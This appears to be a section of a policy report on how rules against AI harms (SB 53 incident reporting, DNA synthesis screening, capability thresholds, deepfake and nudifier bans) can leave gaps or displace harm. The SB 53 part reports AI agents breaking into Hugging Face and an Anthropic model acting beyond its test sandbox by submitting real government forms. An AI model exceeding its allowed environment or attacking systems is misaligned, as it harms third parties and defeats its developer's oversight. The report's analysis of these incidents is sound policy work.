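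The requirement for testing at every stage is one of the most useful changes, because it doesn't depend on predicting the next incident. It also closes a gap that the break-ins revealed, since SB 53 requires a published report only when a company releases a model. The cap on self-improvement is closer to SB 53's original approach of naming harms in advance, so legislators will face the same drafting problem as before. If the cap applies only when AI does all the work of designing a successor, it won't cover a company where AI does nearly all of it.

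Emergency shutdowns could also displace harm. If hospitals or power companies rely on a model, an order to switch it off could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Pipeline operators raised a similar objection when TSA applied office security measures to industrial equipment. The risk is manageable if the state and the companies work out which customers need a substitute before an emergency, and preferably before the state has the power to order a shutdown.

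Most of the recommendations need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Australia has so far responded to the break-ins with 18 recommendations and a plan to create a regulator. A regulator is a general measure because a permanent body can act on dangers that no statute names, if its powers allow it.

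### Too narrow or too broad

Some critics think that even an expanded reporting rule will be too narrow, because it will still apply only to frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new regulation, identifies a June experiment, rather than the Hugging Face attack, as the worrying event of the summer. In that experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, small enough to run on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it. SB 53's drafters also anticipated this problem, writing in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

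An incident Anthropic disclosed in October shows how a definition modelled on the break-ins could miss the next case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

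In the episode with the visa applications, a model acted on the real world while its developer thought it was confined to a test, as in the break-ins, where this was the cause for alarm. But the episode involved no cyberattack, no stolen data and no obvious deception. If California's new definition lists cyberattacks by agents, the visa applications will fall outside it. The phrase "a range of loss-of-control incidents" could include them, depending on how legislators write the definition. Officials learned of the episode because Anthropic chose to report it to the government.

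A broader definition can also be harder to apply. Models in testing often do unexpected things, and if all of these were reportable, companies would either flood the state with reports or decide for themselves which ones mattered. LawAI has proposed redrafting SB 53 around events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting past its developer's controls.

Some critics of the general measures doubt that California should be regulating AI. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the eight who opposed SB 1047, says he doesn't regret it and that regulation is better done at the federal level. President Donald Trump wants to speed up AI development to compete with China, and has called proposals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". California's own policies are also in tension. According to SB 53's findings, the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the November baseline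 standards would apply to every AI company. Matias and Zhang's worm is a reason to include smaller developers, but a start-up with ten employees can't afford the same testing as OpenAI. How much this tension matters will depend on whether the standards vary with what a model can do.

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's modest approach as a way to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules. Legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. This is a sensible reply to people who wanted a finished rulebook in 2025, but a weaker defence of the incident definition, because a law meant to gather evidence didn't gather the most relevant evidence so far when it appeared. Singer and colleagues accept that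 California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Officials in Washington have so far relied mostly on demands and advice. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

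Congress could also remove the state rules before California has fixed them. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill that would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and replace them with federal duties. The post supports federal rules but points out a drafting flaw: the bill doesn't make the override depend on the federal duties surviving in court. If judges struck down the duty to publish safety information, for example, the states would still be barred from imposing their own.

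## AI and bioweapons: lists of agents, sequences and capabilities

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice name biological weapons among the harms that AI developers must prepare for. American law has used lists to guard against these weapons since 1996, when Congress ordered the first list of dangerous microbes and toxins. DNA manufacturers later began checking orders against lists of genetic sequences, and AI developers now test their models for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon.

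### Plague by mail order

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from a Maryland laboratory that supplies microbes to researchers. He said he was researching a book. Federal law did not prohibit private individuals from possessing such bacteria. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that he admitted one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation.

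Congress responded to the plague purchase with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, according to *Bioterrorism*, a short history by the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the controls. The section required the health department to list the most dangerous agents, now known as "select agents", and to regulate their transfer. An older page from the same programme, then called the National Select Agent Registry, links the Act as a whole to the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Both accounts can be right, because the bombing created pressure for a terrorism law and the plague purchase explains why one section of it dealt with microbes.

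The 1996 rule closely matched the purchase, since it covered laboratories that sent or received listed agents but not people who already had them. In October 2001 someone posted four letters containing anthrax, which made 22 people ill, five of whom died. Congress then tightened the controls. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes how the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could access listed agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the controls to possession and use.

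In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute had carried out the anthrax letter attack alone. He had died the month before, so no court tested the allegation. If it is correct, he didn't need to order anthrax, because his job already gave him access to it. The attack then exposed a gap in what the 1996 rule covered, but the rule had not made an attack by an authorised researcher more likely.

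### More laboratories, more insiders

The response to the letters was less clearly harmless in this way. The government wanted vaccines, treatments and tests for biological weapons, and scientists develop these in high-containment laboratories, the two most secure of four grades. In 2009 GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress) traced the recent expansion of these laboratories to the anthrax attacks and found that it had initially lacked a coordinated strategy. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) dates the start of the growth to the 1990s but says that it accelerated after 2001. In the same report, GAO criticised the lack of any assessment of how many of these laboratories the country needed.

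More laboratories presumably meant more people with access to dangerous agents, and GAO told Congress in 2009 that the FBI's allegation had raised additional concerns about insider misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* says that the laboratories are critical to biodefence but could also supply an attacker with materials or training.

Insider risk depends on how many people have access and how likely each of them is to misuse it. If the number of people triples, vetting has to remove two-thirds of the risk per person to keep the total where it was. The laws of 2001 and 2002 brought in stricter vetting, but misuse is so rare that nobody can measure the risk per person before or after them, and a run of years without another attack doesn't show whether the total risk rose.

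I think the response probably increased the opportunities for an insider, because research money increased the number of people who could handle anthrax. The list of agents and its background checks reduced that number. Any added insider risk would therefore be displacement caused by the spending, and we would have to weigh it against the vaccines and treatments that the spending produced, some of which may also help in natural outbreaks.

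The list also burdened researchers. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003), a student newspaper, described the case of Tom Foral, a University of Connecticut graduate student who kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue after his professor told him to clear out a freezer. Prosecutors charged him under the PATRIOT Act in July 2002. The newspaper reported that other scientists had moved to different research because they feared fines of $250,000 or up to ten years in prison. After GAO's 2009 report, Peter Palese, a virologist at Mount Sinai School of Medicine, told The Scientist that restrictions were driving good scientists away and would not stop a "mad scientist" intent on doing harm.

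*Pathogen Security* cites a more serious version of the argument. Casadevall and Relman suggested that the rules could hinder work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to biological weapons. A rule against bioweapons would then make them more damaging, which would be displacement in the full sense. But a prosecution and a virologist's opinion don't show how much research the country lost, and biodefence funding drew other scientists into the field in the same years.

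### Checking DNA orders against a list

Controls on microbes matter less if someone can make the microbe from its genetic sequence. Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them said they had meant it as a warning. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the select agent rules apply to some whole genomes but leave out many shorter sequences of concern.

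*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how DNA manufacturers started to check orders before the government asked them to. After the anthrax letters, the company Blue Heron tried software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a small, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which embarrassed the companies that weren't checking. The US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

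A law Congress passed in December 2004 shows how hard it is to define a dangerous sequence in a statute. The law criminalised synthesising the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its genetic sequence. That definition arguably covered the related virus used as the smallpox vaccine. A federal advisory board recommended repealing the law two years later. Manufacturers set up a consortium in 2006, partly to prevent more laws like it.

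Screening software usually searches a large database of known sequences for the closest match to an order. If that match is a "sequence of concern", a person reviews the order and the customer. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond sequence similarity* that the software flags harmless DNA because it comes from a regulated organism, and that it can pass harmful DNA that doesn't closely resemble any listed sequence of concern.

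### The redesigned proteins

AI has made that second error more likely. Biologists use AI tools to design proteins for medicines and industrial products, and a designed protein may do the same job as a natural one without closely resembling it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software would recognise AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They worked with four DNA synthesis companies and ran the test entirely on computers.

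The software did badly at first, and one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. The researchers kept the results confidential while they and the companies developed an update. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to remain harmful. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the work took ten months, and DNA companies around the world received the update.

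The first figure probably makes the danger look larger than it was. Nobody manufactured the proteins, so we don't know how many would have worked, and someone with a sequence is still a long way from having a weapon. On the other hand, 97% is an average for the designs in this study, so we can't infer from it how the software would do against later design tools.

If attackers began redesigning proteins to get past the list, that would be substitution, as when card thieves moved online. This study found the weakness before any such attack was known. Biologists developed the design tools for other purposes, so the list didn't create the danger, and for now the weakness is better described as a coverage gap. It is also a good example of a near miss that people acted on. The comparable TCAS software repair reached the last European airliners more than a decade after Überlingen, though updating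 a DNA company's software is much easier than updating a fleet of aircraft.

### Screening by function

Abel and colleagues propose that screeners also check what a sequence could do. No existing software can predict the function of every protein, but a screener only has to rule out, with enough confidence, that the protein performs one of a limited number of harmful functions.

The proposal is to begin with toxins, because scientists understand them best, and to train a small specialised model to recognise each type. Each model would clear an order, flag it, or mark it as uncertain, and an expert would review the orders it didn't clear. Models for more complicated hazards would come later. The new checks would run alongside the existing lists.

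This resembles the way drug regulators score nitrosamines by their structure. The advisory board that criticised the smallpox law in 2006 had already suggested exploring a function-based approach in the same report. Since then, prediction has become good enough to try it, at least for toxins.

False alarms are one of the harder problems. If a company runs 20 specialised models that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless orders, and their errors are independent, an expert will have to review about 18% of harmless orders (1 − 0.99²⁰). Manufacturers found manual review expensive in 2009, when falling DNA prices left little money to pay for it. That year, two large companies tried to replace it with a faster automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep up to date, but they withdrew the plan after critics said it would catch less. A function-based system that sends too many orders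 for review would again tempt companies to automate the review.

The safeguard could also become a hazard. Training a model to recognise harmful variants requires a collection of examples that would be useful to an attacker. Abel and colleagues want to start with toxins that the open literature already describes in detail, and to restrict access to anything more sensitive. That seems sensible. The Hugging Face attack is a reminder that people can build something dangerous to guard against it and then fail to contain it.

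Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they have a commercial interest in how the rules develop. They would also have to make function-based screening work, and they are fairly open about what it can't yet do.

### The screening rules in 2026

The US rules changed while this research was under way. In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the planned stages. The second would have covered sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from an unlisted organism. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. It came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

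NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, who must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and verify their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the definition of a sequence of concern and test the screening software with simulated attacks. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the lab, must refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

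These tests improve on letting suppliers vouch for themselves. NIST can also revise the definition as design tools improve, which should make the policy easier to update than a list in a statute. But NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress but doubts whether the money will arrive, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science.

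The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens is in this group, but its share of the risk could be much larger, because a person planning an attack can choose where to buy. NTI, which campaigns for legislation, notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. If the policy makes certified suppliers slower or more expensive, it could send some customers to uncertified ones. The policy is too new for anyone to have measured whether this substitution happens.

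In 王's account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out two other gaps in the policy. Laboratories already own many benchtop machines, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. It also focuses on synthetic DNA, although there are other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

Other governments have mostly gone no further, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, show.

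| Place | Status | Who would have to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill | Private suppliers, under rules that a regulator would write |

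American buyers account for perhaps 30–40% of the world market, so foreign suppliers have a reason to meet US standards whatever their own governments do. Mehta and Hopkins think this could spread screening to other countries through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. They also warn that rules based on lists may soon be obsolete, because AI makes it easier to produce sequences not on them.

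Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the private market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for screening to be required by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies rarely ask for a mandate on their own product, but this one would spare manufacturers that already screen from competing with firms that skip the expense.

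### Capability thresholds for AI models

AI companies have an interest in someone else checking the DNA, but they have also put safeguards on their own models. Usually, a developer sets a capability threshold in advance, defining what level of biological ability would be dangerous, such as giving a person with basic training substantial help towards a weapon. It tests each new model against that threshold and gives any model that reaches it stronger protection against misuse and theft.

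The developers have had trouble telling whether a model has reached the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, without definite evidence that the model could give a novice that kind of help. A biology exam is easy to mark, but it is much harder to establish whether a high score means that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

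The clarity of the threshold is the weakest of the usual reasons for naming bioweapons in a rule. A stronger reason is that an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small chance of one justifies safeguards, and regulators could not wait to learn from a first incident. Another is that the harm has precursors that people can look for. Mehta and Hopkins describe DNA synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. Few other harms that people fear from AI have an equivalent step at which a supplier can check the customer and refuse the order.

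Thresholds on general-purpose models also leave a gap, because they don't cover specialized tools. Wittmann and colleagues used open-source protein design tools that anyone can download, so safeguards on a company's chatbot would have made no difference. DNA screening still applies, because it checks the sequence regardless of which tool produced it. The two safeguards work together better than the controller and TCAS did at Überlingen, since a refusal by one cannot cancel a refusal by the other.

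Model safeguards could still shift some harm elsewhere. If a model refuses ordinary questions about viruses, vaccine researchers may lose time or move to a model with weaker protection, just as some scientists left select agent research after 2001. Giving verified researchers access would reduce this problem, but it would also create a new group of insiders to vet.

Developers might also concentrate on biology and test less for other dangers. They have not dropped other tests altogether, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but those tests could still get too little care. To find out whether developers have shifted attention from other risks to biology, we would need to know how they divided their testing staff and computing time before and after they adopted biological thresholds. The outside evaluators who work with these companies are well placed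 to ask.

A similar worry applies to public money. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives prevention one chapter and devotes others to detection, attribution, response and resilience. Spare hospital beds and laboratories that can quickly identify a new disease help against pathogens that are on no one's list, including those that no person designed.

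## AI and deepfakes: bans on sexual images and the tools that make them

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Sexual deepfakes had been harming people for years before most legislators acted, whereas the rules on AI and bioweapons guard against an attack that hasn't happened.

The first bans came from websites. Reddit closed its main deepfake forum in 2018, and a new site, MrDeepfakes, opened about a week later. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many of the forum's members moved there. By 2023, 48 American states had some kind of law against sharing intimate images without consent, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a federal one. Fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely in January 2024, and in April 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

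### From the image to the tool

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is under 18. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The act also criminalizes threatening to publish such a deepfake, but not making one and keeping it.

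Since 19 May 2026, the Act's second part has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty covers sites that mainly carry users' content and sites that regularly publish such images. It probably doesn't cover a "nudification" site, which removes the clothes from a photograph and returns the result to whoever uploaded it.

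In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The offence came into force in February 2026. Sharing such images was already a crime.

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. After a global outcry, European Union lawmakers agreed in May to ban AI "nudifier" apps (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December.

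According to the Law Society's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers selling an AI system for nudification and selling one without reasonable safety measures against it. The second part matters for a general chatbot like Grok, which xAI did not sell as a nudification tool. A company can keep such a product on the market if it has adequate safeguards. Kitson (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The ban also covers using AI for nudification, but the AI Act generally exempts purely personal use, so the ban will apply mainly to companies.

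Each rule leaves different ways round it:

| Rule | Target | What people can switch to |
|---|---|---|
| US offence, May 2025 | Publishing an image or threatening to | Keeping images private; publishing anonymously or from abroad |
| US removal duty, May 2026 | Platforms that carry images | Foreign sites that ignore requests; email, which the Act exempts |
| British offence, February 2026 | Making an image or asking for one | Anonymous tools and forums, where police struggle to identify users |
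| EU ban, December 2026 | Tools and the companies that supply them | Offshore sites; models already on people's own computers |

The EU ban may not cover everything that caused the outrage. Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis or underwear, but the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers only "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities". The American definition also requires nudity or sexual activity, so a fake picture of a classmate in a bikini seems to fall outside both. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could clarify what counts as "intimate parts".

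### The first days of the European ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The tenth site operated under Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

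The sites' main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that the person in the photograph had consented. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test doesn't prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. To prove one, regulators would need to see how the sites process uploads, or test them with photographs that volunteers have donated for the purpose.

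After one day, it is too early to call the ban a failure, though regulators had known the date for months. Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, complained that Austria had still not named an authority to enforce it. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* sets out fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop these apps from spreading through their services. These questions may achieve more than fines, which are hard to collect from a small company abroad. Mantzarlis found that the nudification sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta.

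Pages that contain no fake image are harder to regulate. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found accessible manipulated images of eight, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. A duty to remove images doesn't cover such a page, and a ban on tools covers it only if authorities treat the link as part of supplying the tool. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to cover gateway sites explicitly.

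### After MrDeepfakes closed

The most careful attempt to measure displacement covers the spring of 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. The site said a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service, but nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025: the "Adult Requests" board on the anonymous message site 4chan, and two pornographic sites that they don't name, to avoid sending them visitors.

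They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the Act and the closure. For each deepfake section, they looked for a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections whose weekly activity had closely matched that section's before 28 April. They then compared the two over the following 23 weeks.

| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
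|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the Act had targeted that section. The three sections in the table diverged more than any comparison section. For 4chan this is fairly weak evidence, because the test included only ten sections, and each had a one in ten chance of diverging the most by luck. Two other sections of Site B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no clear change.

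The Act and the closure evidently did not reduce activity on these forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro go further and conclude that the two events mainly moved activity from one place to another, but there are several reasons to doubt this:

- Posting on Site A began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote. That could be anticipation of the Act, or a response to a British deadline on 16 March for websites to assess their illegal content.
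- 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, which makes its normal level of activity just before the vote hard to judge.
- AI tools were improving quickly. Wan, a video model that anyone can download, came out in February 2025, and Cui and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the videos on the same 4chan board a year later to it. Better tools would increase activity in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

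The increase also looks too large to have come mostly from people leaving MrDeepfakes. That site collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Site A alone gained more than five times that many extra posts a week. Site A also gained about 2,600 extra newly active contributors in 23 weeks, while MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in its whole history. Some of the newcomers may previously have only watched videos on MrDeepfakes, and returning users can be counted more than once. Even so, general growth in deepfakes probably explains much of the increase. Some people surely moved, as they had after Reddit's ban, but the data can't show how many.

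If people did move to 4chan, their victims may have changed. MrDeepfakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, while 4chan has no such rule. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked 1,000 opening posts on the "Adult Requests" board and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the deepfakes on the board showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. Much of that difference arises because the earlier studies looked at a different kind of site. Tools that need only one photograph also contributed, because people can use them on anyone. Still, closing a site with a celebrities-only rule could shift some of the harm to people with less money and publicity to fight it.

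These data end eight months before the removal duty took effect, so they can't tell us whether it works.

### Deleted models that stayed available

Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people in May 2025. Many models on the site were small add-on files that let a general image generator reproduce one person's face, and training one takes as few as 20 photographs. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and, in part, new laws in the United States and Europe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover these models because they are not images, so any influence it had on the ban was indirect.

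Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users had organised to copy them first, helped by the short advance notice of the ban that Civitai gave the original uploaders. A reporter then found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model". A separate website helped people find the one they wanted.

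About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore survived on Hugging Face, and more may have survived elsewhere. Cui and colleagues report a much higher figure. They collected the sexual models that 4chan users were linking to and found nearly all of them on a single archive site. Of the models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the reporter started with deleted models and looked for survivors, while Cui and colleagues started with models that people were still sharing, which favours survivors.

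*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) also found a surge of copying. The day after Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025, a large batch of its harmful models appeared on an archive site. But people kept uploading new ones to Civitai at almost the same rate, 451 in April and 446 in May, so the copying looks more like a backup than a move away from the site. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study imitated real people, so its results are at best a rough guide to deepfakes.

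None of these studies counts how many people used the models before and after the ban. A file with a meaningless name on another site is harder for a newcomer to find, so Civitai's ban may have reduced use even though thousands of copies survived.

There is even less evidence on app stores. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs or put them in minimal clothing. The count shows that the stores had not kept such apps out, but we would need download and web traffic figures to learn where users go when a store removes one.

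### Cloned voices and other impersonation

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images. A fraudster who imitates a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money does not break it, and neither does someone who fakes a video of a politician taking a bribe. The EU ban includes audio, but only if the content is sexual.

These harms are coverage gaps, because they were growing before the rules existed and mostly involve different people with different aims. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. Early that year, the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million to fraudsters who faked a video call with its executives. A person who wants a nude picture of a colleague has no reason to switch to bank fraud when the picture becomes illegal. Extortionists are the most likely exception, since those who threaten people with fake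 nudes might try a different threat, but the Act also covers threats to publish.

Other laws cover some of the gap. Fraud is a crime whatever technology the fraudster uses. Since August 2026, the EU has also required labels on all deepfakes, including audio, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Labels should help viewers of satirical videos, but fraudsters are unlikely to add them.

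### Lawful speech and narrow wording

The removal duty may also lead platforms to take down lawful images. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, but the Act protects one that removes a lawful image in good faith, so granting a doubtful request is the safest choice. The requester must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, but the removal section sets no penalty for abusing the process and gives the poster no procedure for objecting. Someone could use the process against an adult performer's legitimate work or a newsworthy photograph. The criminal offence excludes matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exclusion.

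Any lawful images lost this way would reduce the Act's net benefit. Supporters can reply that the duty applies only to intimate images, and that a week's delay in removing an image usually harms a victim more than a week without it harms a publisher. That seems right for most requests and justifies acting quickly, but it doesn't justify denying the publisher an appeal afterwards. Civitai's ban shows that a company under pressure can remove more than the law requires. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face generated likenesses of Vladimir Putin, which people could have used for political satire.

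American legislators also had a constitutional reason to write narrowly, because the First Amendment protects much false speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. Courts might also have blocked a ban on every kind of deepfake, leaving victims of sexual deepfakes with no federal protection. This is a good reason to limit the Act to realistic intimate images, but it doesn't explain why Congress didn't restrict the tools that make them or pass a separate law against using cloned voices for fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

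### Casual users and determined ones

A rule that stops casual users may be worth having even if determined ones move elsewhere. A teenager who tries a nudification site out of curiosity may give up when it disappears, whereas people who switched from OxyContin to heroin faced withdrawal if they stopped taking opioids.

Running an image model at home takes far more work than uploading a photograph to a website, even with the help of step-by-step guides. The user has to install the software and needs a suitable graphics card, and video requires a much more powerful one.

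The 4chan board weakens this argument somewhat, because people without the equipment or skill can ask others to make the images for them. But a small group of active users makes most of these images, and they would struggle to replace the websites. Cui and colleagues counted 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the board in 41 days, or about 590 a day. The leading nudification sites were receiving about 200,000 visits a day from the EU alone. If one visit in a hundred produced an image, that would be 2,000 images a day, more than three times the board's total output. Grok's estimated 270,000 images a day included milder ones, but the figure gives an idea of how much a popular chatbot can add when its safeguards fail.

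A ban that made the easy tools hard to reach would therefore probably prevent more harm than it pushed elsewhere, provided that authorities enforced it and other easy tools did not replace the banned ones. Researchers could test this by tracking EU visits to the ten sites in the December audit. They would also need to track visits to new sites and activity on forums where people request images, because users might have moved there. Users who hide their location would make EU visits harder to count.

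## What the cases share, where they differ, and what that implies for AI

Deepfake bans have probably pushed some users to other sites. The evidence of displacement is stronger for four older rules. Most of the other rules left gaps or have effects that nobody has measured.

| Case | Trigger | Rule | Path or gap | Causal evidence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money market gates | 2008 run | Fees and gates below 30% liquidity | Anticipation, some interaction | Fairly strong on direction, weak on size | Probably harmful in 2020 |
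| TCAS | Cerritos, 1986 | Collision warnings on airliners | Interaction | Very strong for Überlingen | Large benefit |
| Aircraft certification | 737 MAX crashes | 2020 Act | Coverage gap | Weak for diversion of attention | Unknown |
| Chip cards | Counterfeit fraud, then Target | Liability shift | Substitution | Moderate | Small US gain in the first year, larger in Britain |
| Pipelines | Colonial, 2021 | TSA directives | Possible interaction | Weak | Unknown |
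| Glycerin | Panama, 2006 | Test for one poison | Coverage gap, then poor enforcement | Fairly strong against displacement | Unclear |
| Nitrosamines | Valsartan, 2018 | Limits for a whole class | No later failure; some false alarms | Little | Unmeasured |
| OxyContin | Widespread misuse | Company's harder pill | Substitution | Strong on direction, disputed on size | No fall in deaths at first, probably more later |
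| Select agents | Plague order, anthrax letters | Controls on listed microbes | Coverage gap | Weak for displacement | Unknown |
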